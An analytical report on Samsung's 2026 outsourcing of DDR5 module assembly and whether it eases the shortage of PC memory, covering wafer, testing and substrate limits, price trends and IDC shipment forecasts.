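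Server modules would change the result considerably, because a 64-gigabyte server module with error correction needs 40 of the same chips, five times as many as the PC module.

| Share of the 50 million that are server modules | Chips needed a year | Wafers needed a month | PC modules made a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 million | 33,000 | 50 million |
| 20% | 720 million | 60,000 | 40 million |
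| 50% | 1.2 billion | 100,000 | 25 million |

If half of Dreamtech's modules were for servers, it would need chips from three times as many wafers as if all were for PCs, and it would make half as many PC modules. Samsung can also build server modules from higher-capacity chips. Each module then needs fewer chips, but the wafer area falls by less than the chip count because the dies are larger.

Suppose the industry sells about 250 million PCs a year. Fifty million modules would supply a fifth of them with one module each, or a tenth with two each. Laptops with soldered memory would use none, and some modules would go into older PCs as upgrades.

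Dreamtech's factory could thus matter to the PC market if it ran at full capacity and mostly made PC modules. Neither is certain, since the company was also preparing to supply data centres.

### Signs that DRAM wafers are the limit

The shortage reached products that need no module assembly. In June, *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reported that supply constraints had spread from HBM and premium DRAM to almost every kind of memory. A month later, *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026* (Han, 2026) described longer waits for DRAM and rising cost pressure on buyers of servers, PCs and mobile devices.

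Phone makers solder memory directly to the phone's main board. A lack of module assembly could make PC memory scarce, but it would not explain longer waits for phone memory. A shortage of wafers, packaging or testing would explain both.

Samsung's memory lines also ran continuously from January to September. If finished chips had been piling up because they couldn't be assembled into modules fast enough, Samsung would have had less reason to keep making them at full speed.

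Independent module makers can also turn chips into modules. TrendForce's *China Memory Module Maker POWEV Advances DDR5 Push* (May 2026) reported that POWEV had begun volume production of a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module after several large customers approved it. POWEV had launched the module earlier that year. If Samsung had plenty of DDR5 chips and lacked only assembly capacity, it could sell the chips to companies like POWEV, Kingston or V-Color.

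Samsung would also have had a strong financial reason to fix an assembly shortage quickly. According to TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules*, Samsung was selling 64-gigabyte server modules for about $450 at the end of 2025, with a gross margin above 75%. Each module therefore cost less than about $113 to make, including the DRAM. Samsung could have paid an assembler much more than usual and still earned a large profit on each module.

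Adding wafer capacity is far slower and more expensive than adding assembly lines. Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a blog post citing the Seoul Economic Daily, puts the cost of Samsung's next two factories, P5 and P5-2, at more than 160 trillion won (roughly $120 billion). Together they are to process about 600,000 wafers a month for memory and other chips. Samsung aims to start mass production at the first in late 2028.

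At that average cost, capacity for 33,000 wafers a month would cost about 9 trillion won, roughly 80 times as much as Dreamtech's Indian factory and its 2026 expansion together. The comparison is rough, because P5 will make several kinds of chips and Dreamtech's factory also makes phone parts. But the difference in cost is so large that a shortage of wafers should last much longer than a shortage of assembly lines.

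Other new DRAM capacity is coming sooner, though much of it may go to HBM. Borecraft's *Korea’s HBM bet is widening the squeeze into DDR4 and back-end test* reported that Samsung's P3 factory was heading for 115,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. According to the post, Samsung is directing its best capacity to HBM4 and its newest DRAM process. The post also cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that total DRAM output would grow by about 16% in 2026, well below the usual rate. These figures need some caution because the post was partly written by AI and relies on other reports, some of which its writer had seen only in part.

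Wafer supply was therefore the most likely limit on Samsung's DDR5 output in 2026. But Hsiao reported that HBM had filled Samsung's packaging space, which suggests that the back end also had little spare capacity and could have become the next limit.

### Testing and package substrates

Packaging and testing could limit output even if Samsung had enough dies and assembly lines. Borecraft describes a queue for testing at outside companies, where ordinary PC memory waits behind AI processors. It reports that the Taiwanese packaging and testing companies ASE, Powertech and King Yuan Electronics were on course to invest about 370 billion Taiwan dollars in 2026, a record for each. King Yuan was expanding its test capacity by 30–50%.

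However, that expansion is mainly for AI chips. Processors and DRAM usually need different test machines, so a full schedule for AI processors does not necessarily delay DDR5. The two can still compete for floor space, technicians and money for new equipment. The figures are good evidence that the back end was busy, but weaker evidence that DDR5 testers were scarce.

SFA Semicon's planned expansion of its Philippine test plant suggests that both companies expect more memory to need testing. If Lee Dong-ju's forecasts are right, the subsidiary will have some spare capacity in 2027. A test shortage could therefore ease at SFA Semicon while Samsung is still short of wafers.

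Package substrates are a separate problem. Each of the 400 million chips for Dreamtech's modules would need one, and adding packaging machines would not make up for a shortage of substrates.

The evidence on substrates changed during 2026. In July, *Samsung and SK Hynix seek substrate price cuts* (Chen, 2026) reported that the two companies were pressing Korean suppliers to charge less in the second half of the year. The suppliers warned that high material costs were already reducing their margins. A buyer that urgently needs more of a part is in a weak position to ask for a discount, so substrates were probably not Samsung's main shortage that summer. But Samsung and SK Hynix are such large customers that they may have been able to push for lower prices even if substrates were scarce.

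By the autumn, suppliers were raising circuit board prices. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix ramps up SOCAMM2 as material shortages push up PCB prices*, linked the increases to shortages of copper-clad laminate and other materials. Manufacturers make circuit boards from this laminate, which is an insulating board coated with copper. SK Hynix was also ordering more boards for SOCAMM2, a memory module it was making for Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI systems.

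In December, *Making memory chips is getting pricier for Samsung itself* (Shaik, 2026) reported that AI demand was driving up the price of DDR5 substrates for a second time.

A laminate shortage could also delay module assembly, because modules need circuit boards. Even if Dreamtech installed every soldering machine it had planned, it could still have to wait for boards. Outsourcing does not remove this limit, since Samsung's partners may need the same materials as other manufacturers.

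Substrates limit Samsung's production only if suppliers cannot deliver enough of them at any price Samsung is willing to pay. Rising substrate prices do not show how many Samsung failed to get. If suppliers fill every order at a higher price, Samsung's costs rise but its output need not fall. Its margins on memory are large enough to absorb a substantial increase in the price of such a small part.

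Suppliers are responding by adding capacity. *Samsung, SK Hynix expansion puts Korea's chip supply chain to the test* (Wang, 2026) reported that Daeduck Electronics, a Korean maker of circuit boards and package substrates, planned to spend 497 billion won on production facilities through 2027. It was the company's second large expansion announcement of the year. Another Korean supplier, Haesung DS, was also expanding its DDR5 business. But *Haesung DS lands CXMT as DDR5 substrate customer* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company had gained CXMT as a new customer, so some of its extra substrates may go to China.

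### The extra chips from Hwaseong

Samsung's conversion of its old flash factory at Hwaseong gives the partners their best chance of receiving more chips. Chen expected general-purpose DRAM capacity to rise 15% by the end of 2026, though that figure may apply to all of Samsung or only to Hwaseong.

If the 15% increase applies to the whole company, it is large compared with what Dreamtech needs. On the earlier assumptions, Samsung was using 420,000 to 720,000 wafers a month for DRAM other than HBM. The increase would add 63,000 to 108,000 wafers a month, two to three times as many as 50 million PC modules would need. If the figure covers only Hwaseong, the increase would be smaller.

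Many of the extra chips would never go onto a module, because general-purpose DRAM includes memory for phones and for laptops with soldered memory. Samsung would still package and test those chips, but they wouldn't need module assembly.

The timing suits the partners, whose first new lines were due between September and the end of 2026. A wafer takes months to process, so many chips from capacity added late that year will not be ready until 2027. By then, the partners should have had some time to train workers and get customers' approval for the new lines.

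Outsourcing assembly does not help SSD supply in the same way. Samsung made room for DRAM at Hwaseong by closing a flash factory, which reduces the supply of flash chips unless its newer factories make up the difference. More SSD assembly would not replace the missing chips. Even if the partners take on SSDs, PC makers could get more working memory from Samsung without getting more storage.

### How outsourcing could help PC buyers

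The case for Ubergizmo's reading depends on Samsung increasing its supply of DDR5 chips while giving up the space it used to package and assemble them. Ubergizmo itself wrote that the move would maintain the supply of consumer DDR5 while Samsung developed future HBM. That is a more modest aim than increasing supply, but it could still protect PC buyers from a worse shortage.

Suppose Samsung starts with enough dies for 100 modules a month and enough back-end capacity for 105. For simplicity, this example treats packaging, testing and assembly as one stage. New wafer capacity then raises the supply of dies to enough for 115 modules. Samsung also converts DDR5 lines that could handle 30 modules, while its partners add capacity for 40.

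| | Dies, in modules | Back-end capacity, in modules | Finished modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| More dies, no conversion, no outsourcing | 115 | 105 | 105 |
| More dies, conversion, no outsourcing | 115 | 75 | 75 |
| More dies, conversion, outsourcing | 115 | 115 | 115 |

The benefit of outsourcing depends heavily on what Samsung would otherwise have done with its DDR5 lines. In this example, outsourcing adds 10 modules if Samsung would have kept the lines and 40 if it would have converted them.

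Samsung would probably have converted at least some of the lines, because it had promised large volumes of HBM and Wang had reported in July that its new building at Onyang would not start mass production until 2029. Samsung has since brought the opening forward, but only to June 2028. If it had converted the lines without outsourcing, tested DDR5 chips would have waited for assembly, or untested ones for a place on a test line. But Samsung might also have sold more loose chips to independent module makers, which would have reduced the loss to PC buyers.

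This argument holds even if assembly was not scarce in September. Samsung could foresee both the extra chips and the loss of its own lines, and a sensible company would arrange more assembly before it ran short. The partners' new lines may therefore prevent a shortage in 2027.

However, the extra modules may not go to PCs, since Samsung planned to raise server memory's share of its sales. If server customers took all of the 10 or 40 extra modules, PC makers would gain only indirectly, from less competition for the remaining modules.

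### How outsourcing could leave PCs with less memory

Most of the coverage, including Farooqui's report and Udinmwen's, links the outsourcing to HBM. If Samsung lacked space to package HBM, moving DDR5 module assembly out lets it turn more DRAM wafers into HBM. Those wafers can't be used for DDR5.

Suppose Samsung has 100 DRAM wafers and can package HBM from only 20 of them, so it uses the other 80 for conventional memory. If outsourcing the DDR5 work frees enough space to package HBM from 30 wafers, 70 are left for conventional memory. Samsung's partners could assemble many more modules, but they would have an eighth fewer chips to put on them.

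On this account, if Samsung had not outsourced the work, it would have kept its DDR5 lines and made less HBM than it wanted. It would probably have used some wafers for DDR5 instead of HBM, because it could not have packaged them all as HBM and, according to TweakTown, server DDR5 was already more profitable than its HBM at the end of 2025. PC makers could then have ended up with more memory.

New wafer capacity could hide this loss. If Samsung's conventional wafers rose by 15%, from 80 to 92, and it then moved 10 to HBM, it would have 82 left. That is slightly more than before, but about 11% less than if it had moved none. A rise in Samsung's DDR5 output in 2027 would therefore not prove that outsourcing had helped PC buyers.

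The effect may be smaller than in this example because Samsung could also package more HBM by converting Exynos lines at Cheonan and improving its yields. If those measures were enough to meet its HBM commitments, Samsung would have used about as many wafers for HBM even without outsourcing DDR5 modules.

Both effects can occur together. The partners can assemble DDR5 modules that Samsung would have had no room to make, while the space they free at Onyang lets Samsung use more wafers for HBM. In the example, PC buyers would benefit only if the partners added more DDR5 than the 10 wafers would have produced.

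On balance, outsourcing probably helps the supply of PC memory if Samsung was going to convert its DDR5 lines anyway, as its HBM contracts suggest. Even then, it would mainly prevent a loss of modules, because wafers appear to have been the scarcest input in 2026. A large increase in memory for PCs would require Samsung to make more DDR5 chips and sell a substantial share of them to PC makers, which were competing with cloud companies for supply.

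## PC memory prices and PC sales before and after the move

Memory prices were rising long before the outsourcing reports of September 2026, and they kept rising afterwards. In October, a basic memory chip for laptops reached $27.50, its nineteenth monthly record in a row since April 2025 (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*).

PC sales held up at first because buyers stocked up early, then fell sharply in the third quarter of 2026. Both trends make it hard to tell what effect Samsung's new assembly arrangements had.

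### Contract, spot and shop prices

PC makers buy most of their memory at quarterly contract prices. Traders and smaller module makers also buy chips for immediate delivery at the spot price, which changes daily. The shop price of a memory kit covers the chips, the other parts, assembly, and the margins of the module brand and the shop.

The spot price usually changes first, since traders can change their quotes within hours. Retail prices follow as shops replace old stock, and contract prices change at the next round of talks. The price of a finished PC often changes last because its maker may have bought the memory months earlier. TrendForce expected notebooks containing the more expensive memory to reach the market in quantity only in the fourth quarter of 2026 (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

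The spot price can also be a poor guide to what large buyers will pay. In June 2026, spot buyers were resisting higher quotes, and the price of mainstream DDR4 chips rose by only 0.28% (Read, *Memory Spot Price Update*). Yet in early July, suppliers were telling contract customers to expect increases of around 30%, according to *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026). Two weeks later, spot prices for DDR5 modules were at record highs, while contract price increases had begun to slow (Han, 2026, *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*).

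### Quarterly prices in 2026 and forecasts for 2027

Han reported that contract prices rose substantially in each of the first two quarters of 2026. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) gives IDC's figure for the average price of all DRAM in the second quarter. TrendForce made forecasts for the later quarters, and TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reported its forecast for the third quarter.

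The table's separate figure for PC DRAM is less certain than the others. It comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026), which repeats a social media post about TrendForce's estimate.

| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | +47% | average price of all DRAM | TechSpot |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | forecast of DRAM contract prices | TechNews |
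| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | forecast of conventional DRAM contract prices | 蘇 |
| Q4 2026 | +13–18% | estimate for PC DRAM alone | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | forecast of general-purpose DRAM prices | EconoTimes |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | forecast of general-purpose DRAM prices | EconoTimes |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0–5% in each quarter | forecast of general-purpose DRAM prices | EconoTimes |

The percentages get smaller partly because prices are already so high. If memory cost $100 before the second quarter of 2026, a 47% rise would take it to $147. TrendForce's forecast would then add $19–26 in the third quarter and another $17–26 in the fourth. These last two increases are about the same in dollars, although the percentage is lower in the fourth quarter.

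The price forecast for the third quarter may have been too low. World DRAM revenue rose by 24.5% that quarter to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). If prices rose by 13–18%, shipments must have grown by about 6–10%. If prices rose by the 30% that suppliers had signalled, shipments must have fallen by about 4%. We can't tell which happened from revenue alone, and the total includes HBM, which is priced under separate contracts.

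The research firm Counterpoint estimated that third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369% higher than in the same quarter of 2025, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average price of DRAM rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

TrendForce forecasts that DRAM prices will rise more slowly in 2027. Together, its forecasts imply that general-purpose DRAM will cost 8–31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. TrendForce expects contract prices to fall in 2028, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise sooner, around the middle of 2027.

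### The price of a DDR5 kit

A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit, usually two 16-gigabyte modules, is a common choice for a home-built desktop PC. Pritchard reported that in late November 2026 such a kit cost about $675 on average in the United States and that the price was still rising. At the end of 2025, Samsung was selling 64-gigabyte server modules for about $450 each. That was a wholesale price, so comparing the two overstates the increase.

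The kit contains sixteen 16-gigabit chips, so $675 is about $42 per chip, including everything else in the price. Cheaper assembly in India or Vietnam could reduce that only slightly.

Prices in Tokyo's Akihabara electronics district show the same trend. In early November, only one kit of two 16-gigabyte DDR5-6000 modules still cost less than 60,000 yen (about $400 at 150 yen to the dollar), and a kit of two 64-gigabyte modules had risen to 550,000 yen (佐藤, 2026, *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少*). The larger kit cost more than twice as much per gigabyte, probably because it needs higher-capacity chips.

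*Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) was published on 15 September, the day before the outsourcing was first reported outside Korea. It cited Gerry Chen, general manager of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, as saying that module makers had received notices from their suppliers as supply tightened.

Six weeks later, industry sources expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30–50% for the next two to three quarters, according to Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026). Total output is unlikely to fall that far, since Samsung was forecasting 15–20% growth in its own DRAM in the fourth quarter. The estimate makes more sense if it refers to memory available to module makers and other buyers without long-term agreements.

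### PC sales

PC shipments rose 3% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026 because businesses and consumers wanted to buy before prices went up, according to IT之家's *IDC称下半年全球PC市场将迎动荡期* (2026). IDC's shipment figures count PCs sent to shops, distributors and other customers, so they can rise before a price increase even if people are not buying more computers.

In the second quarter, PC shipments fell by 3.8%. IDC had first estimated a 5% drop, according to *IDC* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. In the third quarter, shipments fell by 20.1% to 62.7 million. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes much of that drop to the earlier stockpiling, along with high prices and limited supply. Shops still had unsold PCs and ordered fewer new ones. Third-quarter shipments were also 9.1% lower than in the second quarter, although the third quarter is normally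 busier.

In December, IDC forecast that PC shipments would fall 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million, and another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, Android Authority). By these figures, PC makers shipped about 296 million in 2025, so annual shipments would fall by almost a quarter in two years. The 2027 total would be the lowest since 2005.

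IDC had become more pessimistic during the year. Its June forecast for 2026 was a fall of 11.3%. It has also moved back the date at which it expects memory supply to improve:

| Date of forecast | When IDC expected the shortage to ease |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | not before the end of 2027 |
| July 2026 | early 2028 |
| December 2026 | second half of 2028 |

IDC's December forecast came after the news of Samsung's outsourcing. If IDC took the move into account, it did not expect the move to bring early relief. It expects that even in 2028, much of the new memory capacity will go to AI and server customers first, and PC shipments will recover by only 4%.

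IDC also estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available DRAM and flash memory capacity. PC makers have to share the other half with makers of phones, ordinary servers and other products.

### How PC makers responded

PC makers raised their prices. In June, IDC expected the average notebook to cost 17% more in 2026 than in 2025. In December, it forecast that PC prices would rise another 15.7% in 2027. If the 17% increase applied to all PCs, the average PC would cost about 35% more in 2027 than in 2025.

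Higher prices have protected PC makers' revenue. With shipments down 13.9% and prices up 17%, total spending on PCs would be almost unchanged in 2026. TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) reported in September that PC makers were earning more by selling more expensive machines. In July, CBINEWS reported that revenue from PCs and smart devices had risen 26% in the latest results from Lenovo, the largest PC maker.

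Cheap PCs are disappearing because their small profit margins leave little room to absorb higher memory prices. PC makers can raise the price, use cheaper parts or stop selling the model, according to 199IT's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026). Some PC brands are considering GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, to save money, but this may not help for long because memory makers are cutting production of it.

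PC makers can also sell machines with less memory. Microsoft has made this a little easier by improving Windows 11 on PCs with 8 gigabytes. The company says Windows is up to 20% more responsive on these machines, according to EconoTimes, but they still cannot keep as many large programs open as PCs with 16 gigabytes.

Some laptops are still cheap. Gangwar reported holiday deals on models with 16 gigabytes of memory for less than $500. At the US price of a DDR5 kit, 16 gigabytes would cost about $340, more than two-thirds of the laptop's price. The makers probably bought the memory earlier or under contract. IDC advised people to buy before the holiday season ends because the next batch is likely to cost more.

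Finding another supplier offers limited relief. Modules with Chinese-made dies had been cheaper, but the price gap was narrowing by July. Large companies can try to get memory from an existing supplier instead. In November, Maeil Business Newspaper reported that Apple was close to a multiyear DRAM agreement with Samsung that would start in 2027. IDC warned that some smaller PC makers might have to merge or leave the market.

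PC makers kept buying memory even as their own sales weakened, which 蘇 attributes to their expecting a shortage in 2027. This buying helps explain why PC DRAM prices were still rising in the fourth quarter, when TrendForce expected notebook shipments to fall another 9% after a 14% drop in the third, according to 24/7 Wall St.

### Why prices after September do not reveal the effect of outsourcing

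The smaller percentage increases since September fit Ubergizmo's prediction that Samsung's move would slow price rises without reversing them, but the move may not be the cause. In early July, more than two months before the outsourcing reports, TrendForce had already forecast slower rises.

The partners also had too little time to affect the fourth-quarter contract prices. TrendForce published its forecast by 2 October, about two weeks after the reports. The partners' first new lines were due between September and the end of the year, and would then need time to reach full output.

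Memory makers had already agreed on how much DRAM to deliver to PC and module makers in each quarter of 2026. Samsung could therefore use its partners' lines to meet existing commitments in the fourth quarter without giving PC makers more memory than planned. TrendForce warned that the supply of PC DRAM might shrink in 2027 as manufacturers shifted production to server DRAM.

Samsung's extra DRAM capacity at Hwaseong is due over the same period. If more DDR5 modules reach the market in early 2027, some of the increase will come from Samsung making more chips, regardless of who assembles the modules.

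Weak demand also complicates a before-and-after comparison, because someone who looks only at prices could mistake a fall in PC sales for an increase in supply. Suppose PC makers want 110 units of memory and can get 100. A year later, they want 97 and can get 95. The shortage has shrunk from 10 units to 2, so price rises will probably slow, even though PC makers are receiving less memory.

Comparing Samsung's prices with those of SK Hynix or Micron would not isolate the effect of outsourcing, because the companies sell similar DDR5 in the same market. If Samsung supplied many more modules, its rivals would also find it harder to raise prices. Price limits in long-term agreements complicate the comparison further, because they may make a seller's average price lag behind the market.

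The effect might also be too small to see. By the earlier estimates, 50 million PC modules from Dreamtech would need roughly 4–6% of Samsung's DRAM wafers. Even if Samsung makes 40% of the world's DRAM, that is only about 2% of world output. Some of those modules would have been made anyway, and any effect would be hard to detect in a market where prices were rising by 10% or more a quarter.

TrendForce reported in October that memory makers could not match their mix of server modules to demand because they had limited parts, limited packaging and testing capacity, and limited flexibility in chip production. Extra testing capacity at SFA Semicon could ease one of those limits. But the shortage TrendForce described was in server modules, so PC buyers might benefit only indirectly.

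### Figures that would help

The most useful figure would be Samsung's quarterly shipments of PC modules in gigabytes, counted separately from server modules and phone memory. If PC shipments, not just server shipments, rose while Samsung was also making more HBM, that would support Ubergizmo's view that the move could protect the PC market.

Quarterly output figures from Dreamtech, Hanyang Digitech and SFA Semicon would show whether the new lines were running and what they were making. The amount of DDR5 work Samsung had stopped doing itself would also matter, since some of the partners' output may only replace that work.

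Samsung's stock of finished DDR5 chips could show whether module assembly had been a bottleneck. If chips had been piling up and the stock shrank after the new lines opened, with no fall in chip production, the lines were probably turning the backlog into modules. If there had been no backlog, the new lines might just have replaced Samsung's old ones.

The market figures published since September cover more than PC memory. Evertiq reported that Samsung remained the largest DRAM maker in the third quarter but lost market share, while SK Hynix grew fastest of the three big makers. Those figures measure revenue from all DRAM, and the quarter ended only two weeks after the outsourcing reports. The 4% growth in shipments that Counterpoint reported is for the whole industry and does not separate PCs from servers.

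SFA Semicon's 2027 results could show early on whether part of the plan is working. Lee Dong-ju expected monthly test revenue at the company's Philippine subsidiary to grow more than eightfold between August 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. If the subsidiary gets close to that, Samsung's test machines there are probably in heavy use. Revenue far below the forecast would suggest a delay or fewer chips to test than Lee expected.
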